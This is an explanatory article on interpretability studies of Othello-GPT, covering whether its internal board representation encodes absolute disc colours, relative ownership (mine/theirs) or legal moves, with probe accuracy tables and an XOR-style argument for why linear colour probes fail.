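# What Othello-GPT's board representation is about: absolute colours, relative ownership or legal moves

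## What is Othello-GPT, and how can a board be read out of it?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the moves already played. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it in *Emergent World Representations* to study what language models learn. Language models are trained only to continue sequences of words, and researchers disagree about whether the models learn only correlations among the words or also form an internal model of the process that produced the text. This is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a sentence, so the study used a board game, whose full state is easy to record.

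Li and colleagues recovered the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a much simpler readout works if the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Neither result settles whether the structure inside the network is about the coloured board, the board divided by ownership, or only the squares where the next disc may go.

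### The game

In Othello, two players, Black and White, share an 8×8 board and a set of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, White's on D4 and E5 and Black's on E4 and D5. Black moves first. The letters refer to columns and the numbers to rows, counted from the top.

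To move, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs runs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player must then turn over every disc enclosed this way, in all directions. The turned discs do not set off further captures. A player passes only when no such move is available. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty, and the player with more discs wins.

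Black can open on C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black plays C4, the new disc and the black disc on E4 enclose the white disc on D4, which turns black. White can then reply on C3, C5 or E3. If White plays C3, the new disc and the white disc on E5 enclose D4, which turns white again. The disc on D4 has then changed colour twice in two moves, although neither player has placed a disc there.

Othello is difficult to follow from a list of moves because the list does not directly show the colour of each disc. Discs never leave the board, so the list immediately shows which squares are occupied. But a disc's colour depends on every capture since it was played, and a single move can capture discs on the far side of the board.

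### What the network receives and what it learns

Li and colleagues gave each playable square its own token, the unit of input that a language model would use for a word or part of a word. There are 60 tokens, because the four central squares are full from the start. The network receives each game only as a string of these tokens, which does not specify the colours, the rules or which tokens stand for neighbouring squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) note in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the network has no prior knowledge even that a board exists.

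(Li and colleagues list the four openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4. Those are the openings on a board whose central colours sit the other way round, so their game is a mirror image of the official one. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

The network is an eight-layer GPT-type transformer. It reads up to 59 moves and, after each one, gives every square a probability of being the next move. Li and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it on 20 million computer-generated games, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the move that came next. Since both players' moves are in the same list, the network predicts for Black and for White in turn. They trained a second version on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 human tournament games. "Othello-GPT" here means the version trained on generated games.

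The players in those games had no strategy. Li and colleagues describe the games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree (the branching diagram of all possible games), which, taken strictly, would favour moves that leave more ways to continue. Neel Nanda's 2023 post *Actually Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World* instead says that each move was chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones, and the network's outputs fit his description. He found that legal squares receive nearly identical log-probabilities, around −2, and illegal squares around −11, or roughly 14% for each legal square and less than 0.002% for an illegal one. The best possible prediction is therefore an even spread over the legal moves, and information about which moves are good would not improve it.

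Black moves first and the players alternate, so the number of moves played normally determines whose turn it is. A pass breaks this pattern for the rest of the game unless another pass restores it. Nanda's post lists a special token for passes, but Garg (2026), who re-tested the released network in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports that the input does not mark them. If Garg is right, the network has to infer passes from the moves themselves.

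Othello-GPT predicts legal moves very accurately, but it doesn't implement the rules perfectly. Li and colleagues found that its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in games held back from training, against 93.29% for the same network before training. On 1,000 new random games, Garg found that 58,958 of 58,992 predictions were legal, or 99.94%, with a dip to 98.67% directly after a pass. These figures cover only the top prediction. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up all the probability the network puts on illegal squares and finds that the total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

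Othello-GPT is unlikely to have simply memorised games, because the game tree is far too large for 20 million games to cover. Li and colleagues also tested this directly by training a new network on another 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, a move that begins a quarter of the tree. Its error rate was 0.02%. A network that stored transcripts would have had none to look up for a game beginning with C5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some positions that arise after C5 also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, so a stored position could not have helped it directly. The test is good evidence that the network did not memorise sequences, but much weaker evidence that it represents a board, because a large collection of partial rules about which moves tend to make which others legal might also carry over to unfamiliar openings.

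### Looking inside

Evidence of a board has to come from the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its prediction. Othello-GPT keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list. The vector begins as a learned code for the move's token. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. The layer's "attention heads" use the vectors of earlier moves to compute their part of the update, and the rest of the layer processes each vector on its own. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every square as a weighted sum of the vector's numbers.

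A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to predict a fact from these activations, such as whether D4 is black, white or empty after move 20. Training the probe does not change the network. A linear probe has 512 weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the products and picks the answer with the highest total. In symbols, it computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the residual stream, *W* holds the weights and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Each answer's weights define a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the total for that answer measures how far the activations point that way.

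A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot, such as reversing the meaning of one feature depending on the value of another.

Li and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to label every square black, white or empty. The linear probes had errors above 20% at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes had an error of 1.7% at the best layer, against about 26% on an untrained network. Labelling every square empty would give an error of about 47%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

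A successful probe proves less than it may seem to. The moves and the rules together determine the board, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the board from any activations that preserve the list of moves. Nanda's post describes the extreme case, in which a very powerful probe could extract the moves and play through the game itself. Its accuracy would then reflect the probe's own computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues. Those probes failed on an untrained network, so they are unlikely to have computed the whole board themselves, though they may have computed part of it.

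The other reason is that activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. The information might be a by-product of some other computation, unused by any later layer. Nanda and colleagues call probing "correlational, not causal" for this reason. A more accurate probe doesn't help, because accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

An intervention can test whether the network uses the activations that the probe reads. Li and colleagues chose a square and, in the middle of a run, adjusted the activations step by step until their probe gave a different state for that square. They then let the network finish and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions mostly matched those moves, even for positions that no legal game can reach, so these activations do affect which moves the network predicts.

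Kenneth Li explains the logic with a story in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. One of the friends finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. This match corresponds to a successful probe. It could be a coincidence, or a habit that has no effect on the crow's calls. Then somebody rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which shows that its calls depend on the seeds.

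Suppose the crow does consult the seeds. One kind of seed might stand for black discs and the other for white. Equally, one kind might stand for the discs of the player about to move and the other for the opponent's, in which case the crow has to swap the seeds after every turn.

### Three candidates

The structure inside Othello-GPT might be about any of three things. The absolute board gives all 64 squares as black, white or empty. The relative board gives the same squares as mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player to move. The legal-move set lists the squares on which that player may play next. Here is how each describes the opening from earlier, first after Black's C4 and then after White's reply on C3, leaving out the empty squares.

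| | After C4, White to move | After C3, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute board | Black: C4, D4, E4, D5. White: E5 | Black: C4, E4, D5. White: C3, D4, E5 |
| Relative board | Mine: E5. Theirs: C4, D4, E4, D5 | Mine: C4, E4, D5. Theirs: C3, D4, E5 |
| Legal-move set | C3, C5, E3 | C2, D3, E6, F5 |

The disc on D5 is black in both positions, but its relative label changes from "theirs" to "mine" because the turn has passed to Black. White captures the disc on D4, so its colour changes from black to white, but its label is still "theirs".

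Nobody chose how Othello-GPT encodes the board, so no programmer can settle the argument by explaining what each variable is for. The training data contain no boards either, so whatever Othello-GPT has learned about Othello's board, it has learned from which moves follow which. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves determine a unique board only together with the fixed rules of the game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) vary those rules, so that the same list of moves leads to different boards.

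Every list of moves would stay the same if black and white were swapped throughout, including the starting discs and the player who moves first, so those patterns do not determine the discs' absolute colours. They also do not obviously require the network to represent a whole board. Each example trains the network to predict a move drawn at random from the legal ones, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) points out that some squares have no influence on which moves are legal next. Two different boards can also have the same set of legal moves, and a network that had the right set would need nothing else for its next prediction.

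A probe's success cannot settle what the board representation is about, because the experimenter chooses the labels the probe is trained to predict. Li and colleagues used the labels black, white and empty, and a nonlinear probe predicted them accurately. Nanda and colleagues used mine, theirs and empty, and a linear probe was accurate. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could also predict which moves were legal.

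## Why can a linear probe read "mine or theirs" but not "black or white"?

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on whether that player is black or white. Othello-GPT appears to represent these two facts as separate directions in its activations. To get the colour from them, a probe has to multiply one by the other, but a linear probe can only add weighted values. It can therefore read ownership directly, but its predictions of colour are little better than chance.

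### Accuracy by layer

Nanda and colleagues used the network that Li and colleagues had trained and released. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested the probes on 1,000 new games. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe labelled correctly. Row x⁰ is the residual stream before the first layer, x¹ is the stream after the first layer, and so on.

| Residual stream | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
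|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear black/white probe stops improving after the first layer, but the nonlinear probe improves by another ten points over the following layers. The later activations therefore hold more information about the discs, in a form that the linear black/white probe can't use. A linear probe can read that information when the labels are changed to "mine" and "theirs".

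The published mine/theirs figures are probably listed one layer too early, so the last column should start at x¹. Before the first layer, the vector for each move contains nothing about earlier moves, so no probe could read most of the board from it. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe at that point could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. The first published figure is 90.9%, and a probe that labels that many squares correctly as mine, theirs or empty must tell empty from occupied at least as often. If that figure belongs to the first layer, the series also almost exactly matches the results in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), which reports 90.8% after layer 1, 94.8% after layer 2 and 97.1% after layer 3.

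With the last column moved down by one row, the linear mine/theirs probe scores 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher than the nonlinear black/white probe at each of the first seven layers. The gap between the two linear probes is just as large as it was before the move.

### How Nanda found the labels

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how he arrived at the new labels, and he did not begin with a theory about turns. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move. The change made C1 illegal. He then copied activations from one run of the network into the other, a few at a time, to find out which of them accounted for the difference. One neuron was enough to recover 75% of it. (Nanda numbers the rows from 0, so his C0 is C1 here.)

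To see what the neuron responded to, he ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D2 and a white one on E3, and others had the colours the other way round. Within a game the neuron was active on alternate moves, but in some games those were Black's turns and in others White's. Once he reversed the colours on every other move, D2 always held an opponent's disc and E3 always held one of the current player's. C1, D2 and E3 lie on a diagonal, so this pattern lets the player capture D2 by playing on C1.

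Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". To test this, he trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move, keeping the labels black, white and empty. Both probes were nearly perfect, although a single linear probe for all positions had failed with the same labels.

He then compared the two probes' directions. For each square, he subtracted the weights for "white" from the weights for "black" to get the direction in which the activations move when the probe's output shifts towards "black". The direction for Black's turns was almost exactly opposite to the one for White's turns. The probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns if he swapped its "black" and "white" outputs, though less well in the corners.

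The two probes' directions are more informative than their accuracy. They are opposite, as we would expect if the network has one direction for "this disc belongs to the player about to move". Such a disc is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so the same direction corresponds to "black" in one probe and "white" in the other. If the network had a fixed direction for "the disc on D4 is black", both probes should have found it, and their directions should have agreed. If it used unrelated codes on Black's turns and White's turns, the directions should have been unrelated.

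Nanda did this work in about 20 hours, on an easier task than the original. He left out the first and last five moves of each game and all games that contained a pass, and he measured accuracy on only 100 games. Nanda and colleagues later trained a single probe on all turns, with labels that switch between the players at every move. The last column of the table shows the figures from that probe.

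Nanda reports that, before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the representation was linear and that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of it. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both the original study and the follow-up, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

### Why a weighted sum fails

For an occupied square, let *c* be the disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) and let *p* be the player about to move (+1 for Black, −1 for White). The disc's ownership is then *r* = *c* × *p*, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

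| Player to move | Disc | *p* | *c* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| Black | white | +1 | −1 | −1 (theirs) |
| White | black | −1 | +1 | −1 (theirs) |
| White | white | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

Since *p* × *p* is always 1, it is also true that *c* = *r* × *p*. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either board into the other.

Now suppose that the activations contain *r* and *p* as two separate directions. A linear probe can measure *r* directly. To tell black from white, it has to build a score of the form *ar* + *bp* + *d*, where *a*, *b* and *d* are fixed numbers, and the score has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two rows with black discs require

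*a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0.

Adding these gives *d* > 0. The two rows with white discs require

−*a* + *b* + *d* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *d* < 0.

Adding these gives *d* < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions. This is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of something a linear classifier cannot learn.

A weighted sum such as *r* + *p* − 1 can get three of the four cases right, and is wrong only about black discs on White's turns. A probe that used this rule would label about 87% of all squares correctly, compared with the 75% that linear probes reach. But ordinary probe training does not lead to this rule. The less probability a probe gives to the right answer, the more training penalises it, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. If the four cases are equally common, *c* has no correlation with either *r* or *p*, and the penalty is lowest when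 both have a weight of zero. The probe then gives black and white a probability of one half each.

The algebra also explains why Nanda's two probes pointed in opposite directions. On Black's turns *p* is always +1, so colour and ownership are the same and the probe learns the direction for *r*. On White's turns *p* is always −1, so the probe learns the reverse direction. A probe trained on both kinds of turn gets contradictory examples that cancel out.

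A nonlinear probe avoids the problem because a hidden layer can multiply numbers of this kind. Two hidden units are enough for a square:

*r* × *p* = ReLU(*r* + *p*) + ReLU(−*r* − *p*) − 1.

If *r* and *p* are equal, one of the ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, giving +1. If they differ, both terms are 0, giving −1. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues learned to do something like this. The layer-by-layer figures fit his guess, since the nonlinear black/white probe improves along with the linear mine/theirs probe and stays slightly behind it. It is still a guess because he did not examine how the nonlinear probe worked. He had considered starting his project that way but thought it would be too laborious.

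By the same argument, if the network had directions for colour and turn instead, a linear probe would succeed with black and white and fail with mine and theirs. If it had directions for both colour and ownership, both probes would succeed. The black/white probe fails, so Othello-GPT does not seem to keep a second, linearly readable copy of the board in absolute colours. This does not settle whether the representation is *about* ownership, because ownership and turn together still determine the colours.

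The network may represent discs by owner rather than colour because the rules treat both players alike. Hazineh and colleagues point out that working out a legal move requires knowing only which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The neuron that Nanda found can detect the same capture for either player, whereas a neuron that responded to fixed colours could detect it for only one.

### What 75% accuracy means

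If this explanation is right, a linear black/white probe should identify empty squares but do little better than chance on the colour of discs. We can calculate the score that would give.

After *t* moves, 60 − *t* squares are empty. Over the 59 positions that the network reads in a full game, an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 46.9%. A probe that always answered "empty" would therefore be wrong about 53% of the time.

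Li and colleagues report this baseline inconsistently. Their main text gives 52.95% for always guessing "empty", in a passage about error rates, but a footnote gives an error rate of 47%. Counting the squares shows that 52.95% is the error rate and 47% is the accuracy. Garg reports a similar chance accuracy of 0.46.

Suppose a probe recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc at random. On average it gets the 30 empty squares and half of the 34 discs right, which makes 47 squares out of 64, or 73.4%. That is 1.6 points below the best linear black/white result in the table.

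Knowing whose turn it is can account for most or all of the difference. The player who has just moved usually has more discs, because the move added one and turned over at least one more. If that player leads by *D* discs and the opponent then turns over *k* discs, the opponent's lead becomes −*D* + 1 + 2*k*. The two successive leads add up to 1 + 2*k*, or at least 3, so they average at least 1.5. For example, in the opening C4, C3, Black leads by 3 after the first move and the players are level after the second.

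A probe could exploit this by giving every disc the colour of the player who has just moved. It would get at least 74.6% of all squares right, or 75.4% if moves turned over two discs on average. The observed accuracy is 75.0%. A linear black/white probe could therefore reach its score using only which squares are empty and whose turn it is, without any information about the colours of particular discs.

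A linear probe can easily read whether a square is empty, because emptiness does not depend on colour or turn. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention heads in the first layer transmit which moves have been played. For each move, they compared what those heads write with the direction their probe had learned for "empty" on the same square. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 is exactly opposite). After this attention step alone, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. This explains why the linear black/white probe plateaus so early.

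Even an untrained network preserves some record of which moves have been played. On such a network, the linear black/white probes of Li and colleagues were right 71% to 73% of the time, which is close to the score for emptiness and a coin toss. (The table of Nanda and colleagues gives only about 35% for a random network. That is below what a probe would score by always answering "empty", so the earlier figures are the better baseline.)

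The 79.6% accuracy of Li and colleagues' best linear black/white probe on the trained network fits less well. If the probe recognised every empty square, it must have classified about 62% of the discs correctly, compared with 53% for the best such probe in the table. Nanda and colleagues got about 75% on the same released network, as did Garg, and Hazineh and colleagues got between 74.9% and 75.8% on a network of their own. It is unclear why Li and colleagues' figure is higher. Even at that figure, the probe would misclassify more than a third of the discs.

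### How much of the score requires captures?

A high score might also reflect information that the network did not have to work out. Remembering who played on each square, while ignoring all flips, could still label many squares correctly. Garg measured how accurate this method would be.

Garg trained several kinds of classifier, including boosted decision trees and small neural networks, on simple summaries of the moves, without access to Othello-GPT's activations. The simplest summary contained only the move number and the location of the square. A fuller one added whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and how far it was from the latest move. The fullest also included whether anyone had played on the square, which player had, and how long ago. This summary amounts to a board on which nobody turns over any discs.

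The best accuracy from a summary is the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy possible from the complete list of moves, which is exactly 1 because the moves and the rules determine the board. Garg then measures how much of the distance between them a probe covers:

*U* = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A *U* of 1 means the probe is perfect, 0 means it does no better than the summary, and a negative value means it does worse. The linear mine/theirs probe has an accuracy of 0.986, and the highest floor is 0.81. The probe is therefore about 0.18 above the floor, out of a possible 0.19, and Garg's unrounded figures give a *U* of 0.92.

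| What the summary contains | Floor, black/white | *U*, linear | *U*, nonlinear | Floor, mine/theirs | *U*, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe is 74% accurate, which is below the highest floor. Garg concludes that disc placement alone explains its score. This is right insofar as the score gives no evidence that the network tracks captures. But the probe may not be using placement either, since knowing only which squares are empty and whose turn it is would be enough to reach about 75%.

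The linear mine/theirs probe's accuracy is much harder to attribute to the probe itself. Knowing who placed each disc gives the right owner for only about 65% of the discs on the board, because later captures change so many of them. The probe gets nearly all of them right, so the activations must reflect the captures. The probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it is unlikely to have computed the captures itself.

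The 45% for the nonlinear black/white probe probably understates how much information about colour the activations contain. Garg trained these probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, and the nonlinear one reached 89.2% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues reported 98.7% for this kind of probe on the same network, which would be more than 90% of the way from the same floor to perfect accuracy. Colours do seem harder to learn from the activations than ownership, since the linear mine/theirs probe reached 98.6% with the same small set of positions.

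Garg's summaries also show the multiplication problem without involving Othello-GPT. The fullest summary records whether the player about to move or their opponent placed each disc. A linear classifier trained on it reaches 0.80 for mine/theirs but only 0.76 for black/white, while the best classifier of any kind reaches 0.81 and 0.80 respectively. The black/white labels therefore gain much more from a nonlinear classifier, as we would expect if getting absolute colours requires combining relative ownership with the turn.

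These floors depend on what Garg let the summaries include. If a summary included a rough rule for guessing captures, its floor would be higher, and every probe would cover a smaller share of the distance from floor to ceiling. Garg acknowledges this. A higher floor would matter most for the nonlinear black/white probe, which is only nine points above the highest floor, and much less for the linear mine/theirs probe, which is close to the ceiling.

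### Other networks

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network on random Othello games and found the same contrast. Their linear black/white probes stayed near 75% accuracy at every layer, while the mine/theirs probes rose from 90.8% to 99.5%. The contrast therefore does not depend on the particular weights that Li and colleagues released.

They also trained smaller networks, including one with a single layer and a single attention head. That network predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read mine and theirs in these smaller networks too, and probes on the first layer were about equally accurate whether the network had one, four or eight layers. In the eight-layer network, the first-layer probe was about 91% accurate, roughly ten percentage points above Garg's highest floor. One layer therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect of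 captures, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different games and networks.

The evidence from the smaller networks is weaker. Hazineh and colleagues trained only mine/theirs probes on them, so they did not test whether black/white probes would fail. They also found that changing the board represented in a one-layer network's activations did not have the effect on its predictions that it had in deeper networks. A probe can apparently read ownership from a network that does not use it, at least not in the form the probe finds.

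Chess is a less certain case. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a network that Karvonen had trained on 16 million human chess games. It had the same architecture as Othello-GPT, took the written record of the moves as input, and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. They report that a linear probe can also recover the chessboard from the network's activations.

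The chess result shows that linear probes can read boards in games other than Othello, but it does not necessarily show the same contrast between colour and ownership. That depends on whose turn it was in the positions the probe read. If White was always about to move, "white" and "mine" were the same label, and a linear probe would work equally well whichever of the two the network represented. Karvonen and colleagues' descriptions leave this unclear. They list the pieces by colour, from the white king to the black king, but one of their examples is a feature that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move.

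We also cannot assume that a chess network would represent the board as Othello-GPT does. In chess, White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so swapping the colours of the pieces and the turn can change the legal moves. Absolute colour would therefore be more useful to a chess network. We could check which representation it uses with Nanda's comparison, by training one probe on White's turns and another on Black's, both with the labels white and black, and seeing whether their directions agree or are opposite.

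## How are the three candidate domains related?

If we swap the colour of every disc on an Othello board and also give the turn to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. This is because legal moves are defined only in terms of the player's own discs and the opponent's.

Because of this symmetry, the relative board alone determines the legal moves. Write *L*(*c*, *p*) for the legal moves when the discs have colours *c* and player *p* is to move, with +1 for black and −1 for white as before. The symmetry is then

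*L*(*c*, *p*) = *L*(−*c*, −*p*).

The relative board *r* equals *c* when Black is to move and −*c* when White is to move. By symmetry, White has the same moves that Black would have with the colours reversed, so the legal moves are always *L*(*r*, +1), which can be computed from *r* without knowing the actual colours or whose turn it is.

The starting position is a simple example.

| Discs | To move | Relative board | Legal moves |
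|---|---|---|---|
| White D4, E5; Black E4, D5 | Black | Mine: E4, D5. Theirs: D4, E5 | C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| White D4, E5; Black E4, D5 | White | Mine: D4, E5. Theirs: E4, D5 | C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| Black D4, E5; White E4, D5 | White | Mine: E4, D5. Theirs: D4, E5 | C4, D3, E6, F5 |

In the official starting arrangement of discs, Black and White have no legal moves in common. To work out the legal moves, we therefore need to know whose turn it is as well as the colours of the discs. If we swap the colours and let White go first, White has the same legal moves that Black had.

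### Converting one board into the other

If nobody has passed, the absolute board determines whose turn it is. The game starts with four discs, and each move adds one and removes none. Black moves first, so it is Black's turn when the number of discs is even and White's when it is odd.

The absolute and relative boards have the same number of discs. If neither player has passed, anyone who has one board can count the discs to work out whose turn it is and, if White is to move, reverse the labels to get the other board. Each absolute board that can arise without a pass therefore corresponds to exactly one relative board, and vice versa, so the two boards as a whole contain the same information.

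In any single position, absolute colours and relative ownership differ only in whether "mine" means black or white, which is one yes-or-no fact for the entire board. Both descriptions mark the same squares as empty, and two discs of the same colour always have the same owner.

If we know only that the disc on D4 is "mine", we can't tell its colour. We also need to know whether the total number of discs is odd or even, and adding one disc anywhere on the board would change which colour "mine" refers to. So although the complete colour board and the complete ownership board can each be worked out from the other, a single square's label on one doesn't determine its label on the other. This is why a linear probe can succeed with one set of labels and fail with the other.

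Some tests are designed not to detect this difference. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune networks on many small datasets in which every board has a random label of 0 or 1. They then check whether a network makes the same prediction for two games that reach the same board. Without passes, two games with the same absolute board also have the same relative board, so the test gives the same result for either kind of board. Vafa and colleagues point out that the test, unlike an ordinary probe, is insensitive to equivalent representations. Such a test can help to distinguish a board from a set of legal moves, but not absolute from relative colours.

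### What a move changes

The two boards differ much more in how they change from one turn to the next. Suppose the board has 20 discs, and Black plays a move that captures two of them.

| Squares | Number | Absolute label | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new disc | 1 | empty → black | empty → theirs |
| The captured discs | 2 | white → black | theirs → theirs |
| All other discs | 18 | no change | mine → theirs, or theirs → mine |

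The absolute board changes on three squares and the relative board on 19. The captured discs keep their relative label because their owner and the player to move both change. They belong to White when Black is to move and to Black when White is to move, so they are "theirs" both before and after the move.

If a move captures *k* of the *n* discs already on the board, the absolute board changes on 1 + *k* squares and the relative board on 1 + *n* − *k*. The relative board changes less only when the move captures more than half of those *n* discs.

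This affects how we should describe a capture. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to find the discs captured on the latest move, and describe those discs as the difference between the previous board and the current one. That is right for the absolute board, apart from the new disc, but on the relative board the captured discs are the only ones whose labels stay the same.

Othello-GPT can't store one board and update it after every move. As Nanda explains, a transformer has to work out the boards after all the moves in parallel, using a fixed number of layers. Absolute colours would save a lot of work for a program that did update a stored board, but this is not a strong reason to expect them in Othello-GPT.

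### How much detail the legal moves leave out

The relative board determines the legal-move set, but many relative boards share the same set. Vafa and colleagues call this grouping the "next-token coarsening" of the board. If φ(*x*) is the board that a list of moves *x* leads to, they define *q* so that

*q*(*x*) = *q*(*x*′) if and only if φ(*x*) and φ(*x*′) allow the same next moves.

They use this definition to test whether trained networks group boards by their legal moves, but the rules already allow different boards to have the same legal moves, even after a single move. If Black opens with C4, White can reply on C3, C5 or E3. If Black opens with D3 instead, White has the same three replies. The two boards are mirror images across the diagonal from A1 to H8, and reflecting the three replies across that diagonal gives the same three squares. A network that had only the set of legal moves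 could not distinguish these two openings.

After C4, the white disc on E5 and the black discs on D4, D5 and E4 are enough to make White's three moves legal. Nanda and colleagues use the term "minimum set" for the squares that make the legal moves playable. Discs outside this set can still matter because they may prevent further moves. C4 is outside the minimum set, but if its disc were white, White could also play F4 and capture D4 and E4. To get the legal moves exactly right, a player therefore needs to know that C4 does not hold a white disc, but not whether it is black or empty.

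Near the end of a game, the set of legal moves can leave the colours of almost all the discs undetermined. Suppose only the corner A1 is empty. If B1 is "theirs" and C1 is "mine", A1 is legal because it captures B1, whatever is on the other 61 squares. All 2⁶¹ (more than two billion billion) ways to colour those discs give the same single legal move, though many could never arise in a real game.

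If we coloured the 63 discs at random, A1 would be legal about 87% of the time. A row, a column and a diagonal, each of seven squares, lead away from the corner. A line allows a capture if its nearest disc is "theirs" and at least one of the others is "mine", which is true of 63 of its 128 possible colourings. The chance that none of the three lines allows a capture is therefore (65/128)³, or about 13%. Whatever the colouring, the player to move has only two possible legal-move sets, A1 or nothing, because A1 is the only empty square.

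### The next move and all the moves after it

"The legal moves" could also mean every legal sequence of moves from the current position to the end of the game, since the position determines all of them. Together, these sequences form the continuation tree. The legal-move set, which contains the squares where the next disc may go, is only the tree's first set of branches.

The relative board also determines this tree, regardless of absolute colours. Which discs a move captures depends only on the relative board, just as legality does. So the relative board and the chosen move determine the next relative board, and with it the next legal moves, and so on until the game ends.

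The tree of legal continuations distinguishes many boards that have the same next moves. For example, White has the same three legal replies whether Black opens with C4 or D3. If White replies C3, Black can then play C2, D3, E6 or F5 after the C4 opening, and B3, C4, E6 or F5 after the D3 opening. The sequence "C3, D3" is therefore a legal continuation only after C4.

These two boards have discs on different squares, so they would be easy to tell apart without knowing any colours. The tree can also distinguish boards that have the same squares occupied and the same legal next move. Imagine an endgame in which only A1 and H2 are empty, every disc except B1 is black, and Black is to move. Black's only legal move is A1, which captures B1 and ends the game, because White has no discs left. If the disc on H8 is also white, Black's only legal move is still A1, but White can then play H2 and capture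 the discs from H3 to H7.

While many squares are empty, the tree probably distinguishes nearly all relative boards. Most discs share a line with several empty squares, and with so many possible continuations, any given disc probably affects at least one. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it weakens as the board fills up.

Finished games are a clear exception. Once neither player can move, the tree is empty, whether Black has won by 60 discs or lost by two. The tree also leaves out discs that can no longer affect play. If A1 is the only empty square, 42 of the 63 discs do not share a row, column or diagonal with it, so their colours don't affect any remaining move. The colours of the other 21 matter only because they determine whether A1 is legal. Whenever it is legal, the tree consists of A1 followed by the end of the game, so it contains no more detail than the legal-move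 set.

The player with more discs wins, and discs that the tree leaves out still count, so two boards can have the same tree but different winners. Vafa and colleagues use questions of this kind as test tasks, such as whether there are more black or white discs on the board. Someone who knew the absolute board could answer immediately, while someone who knew only the relative board would also need to know whose turn it is, which they could work out by counting discs if nobody had passed. The tree might not contain enough information to answer the question.

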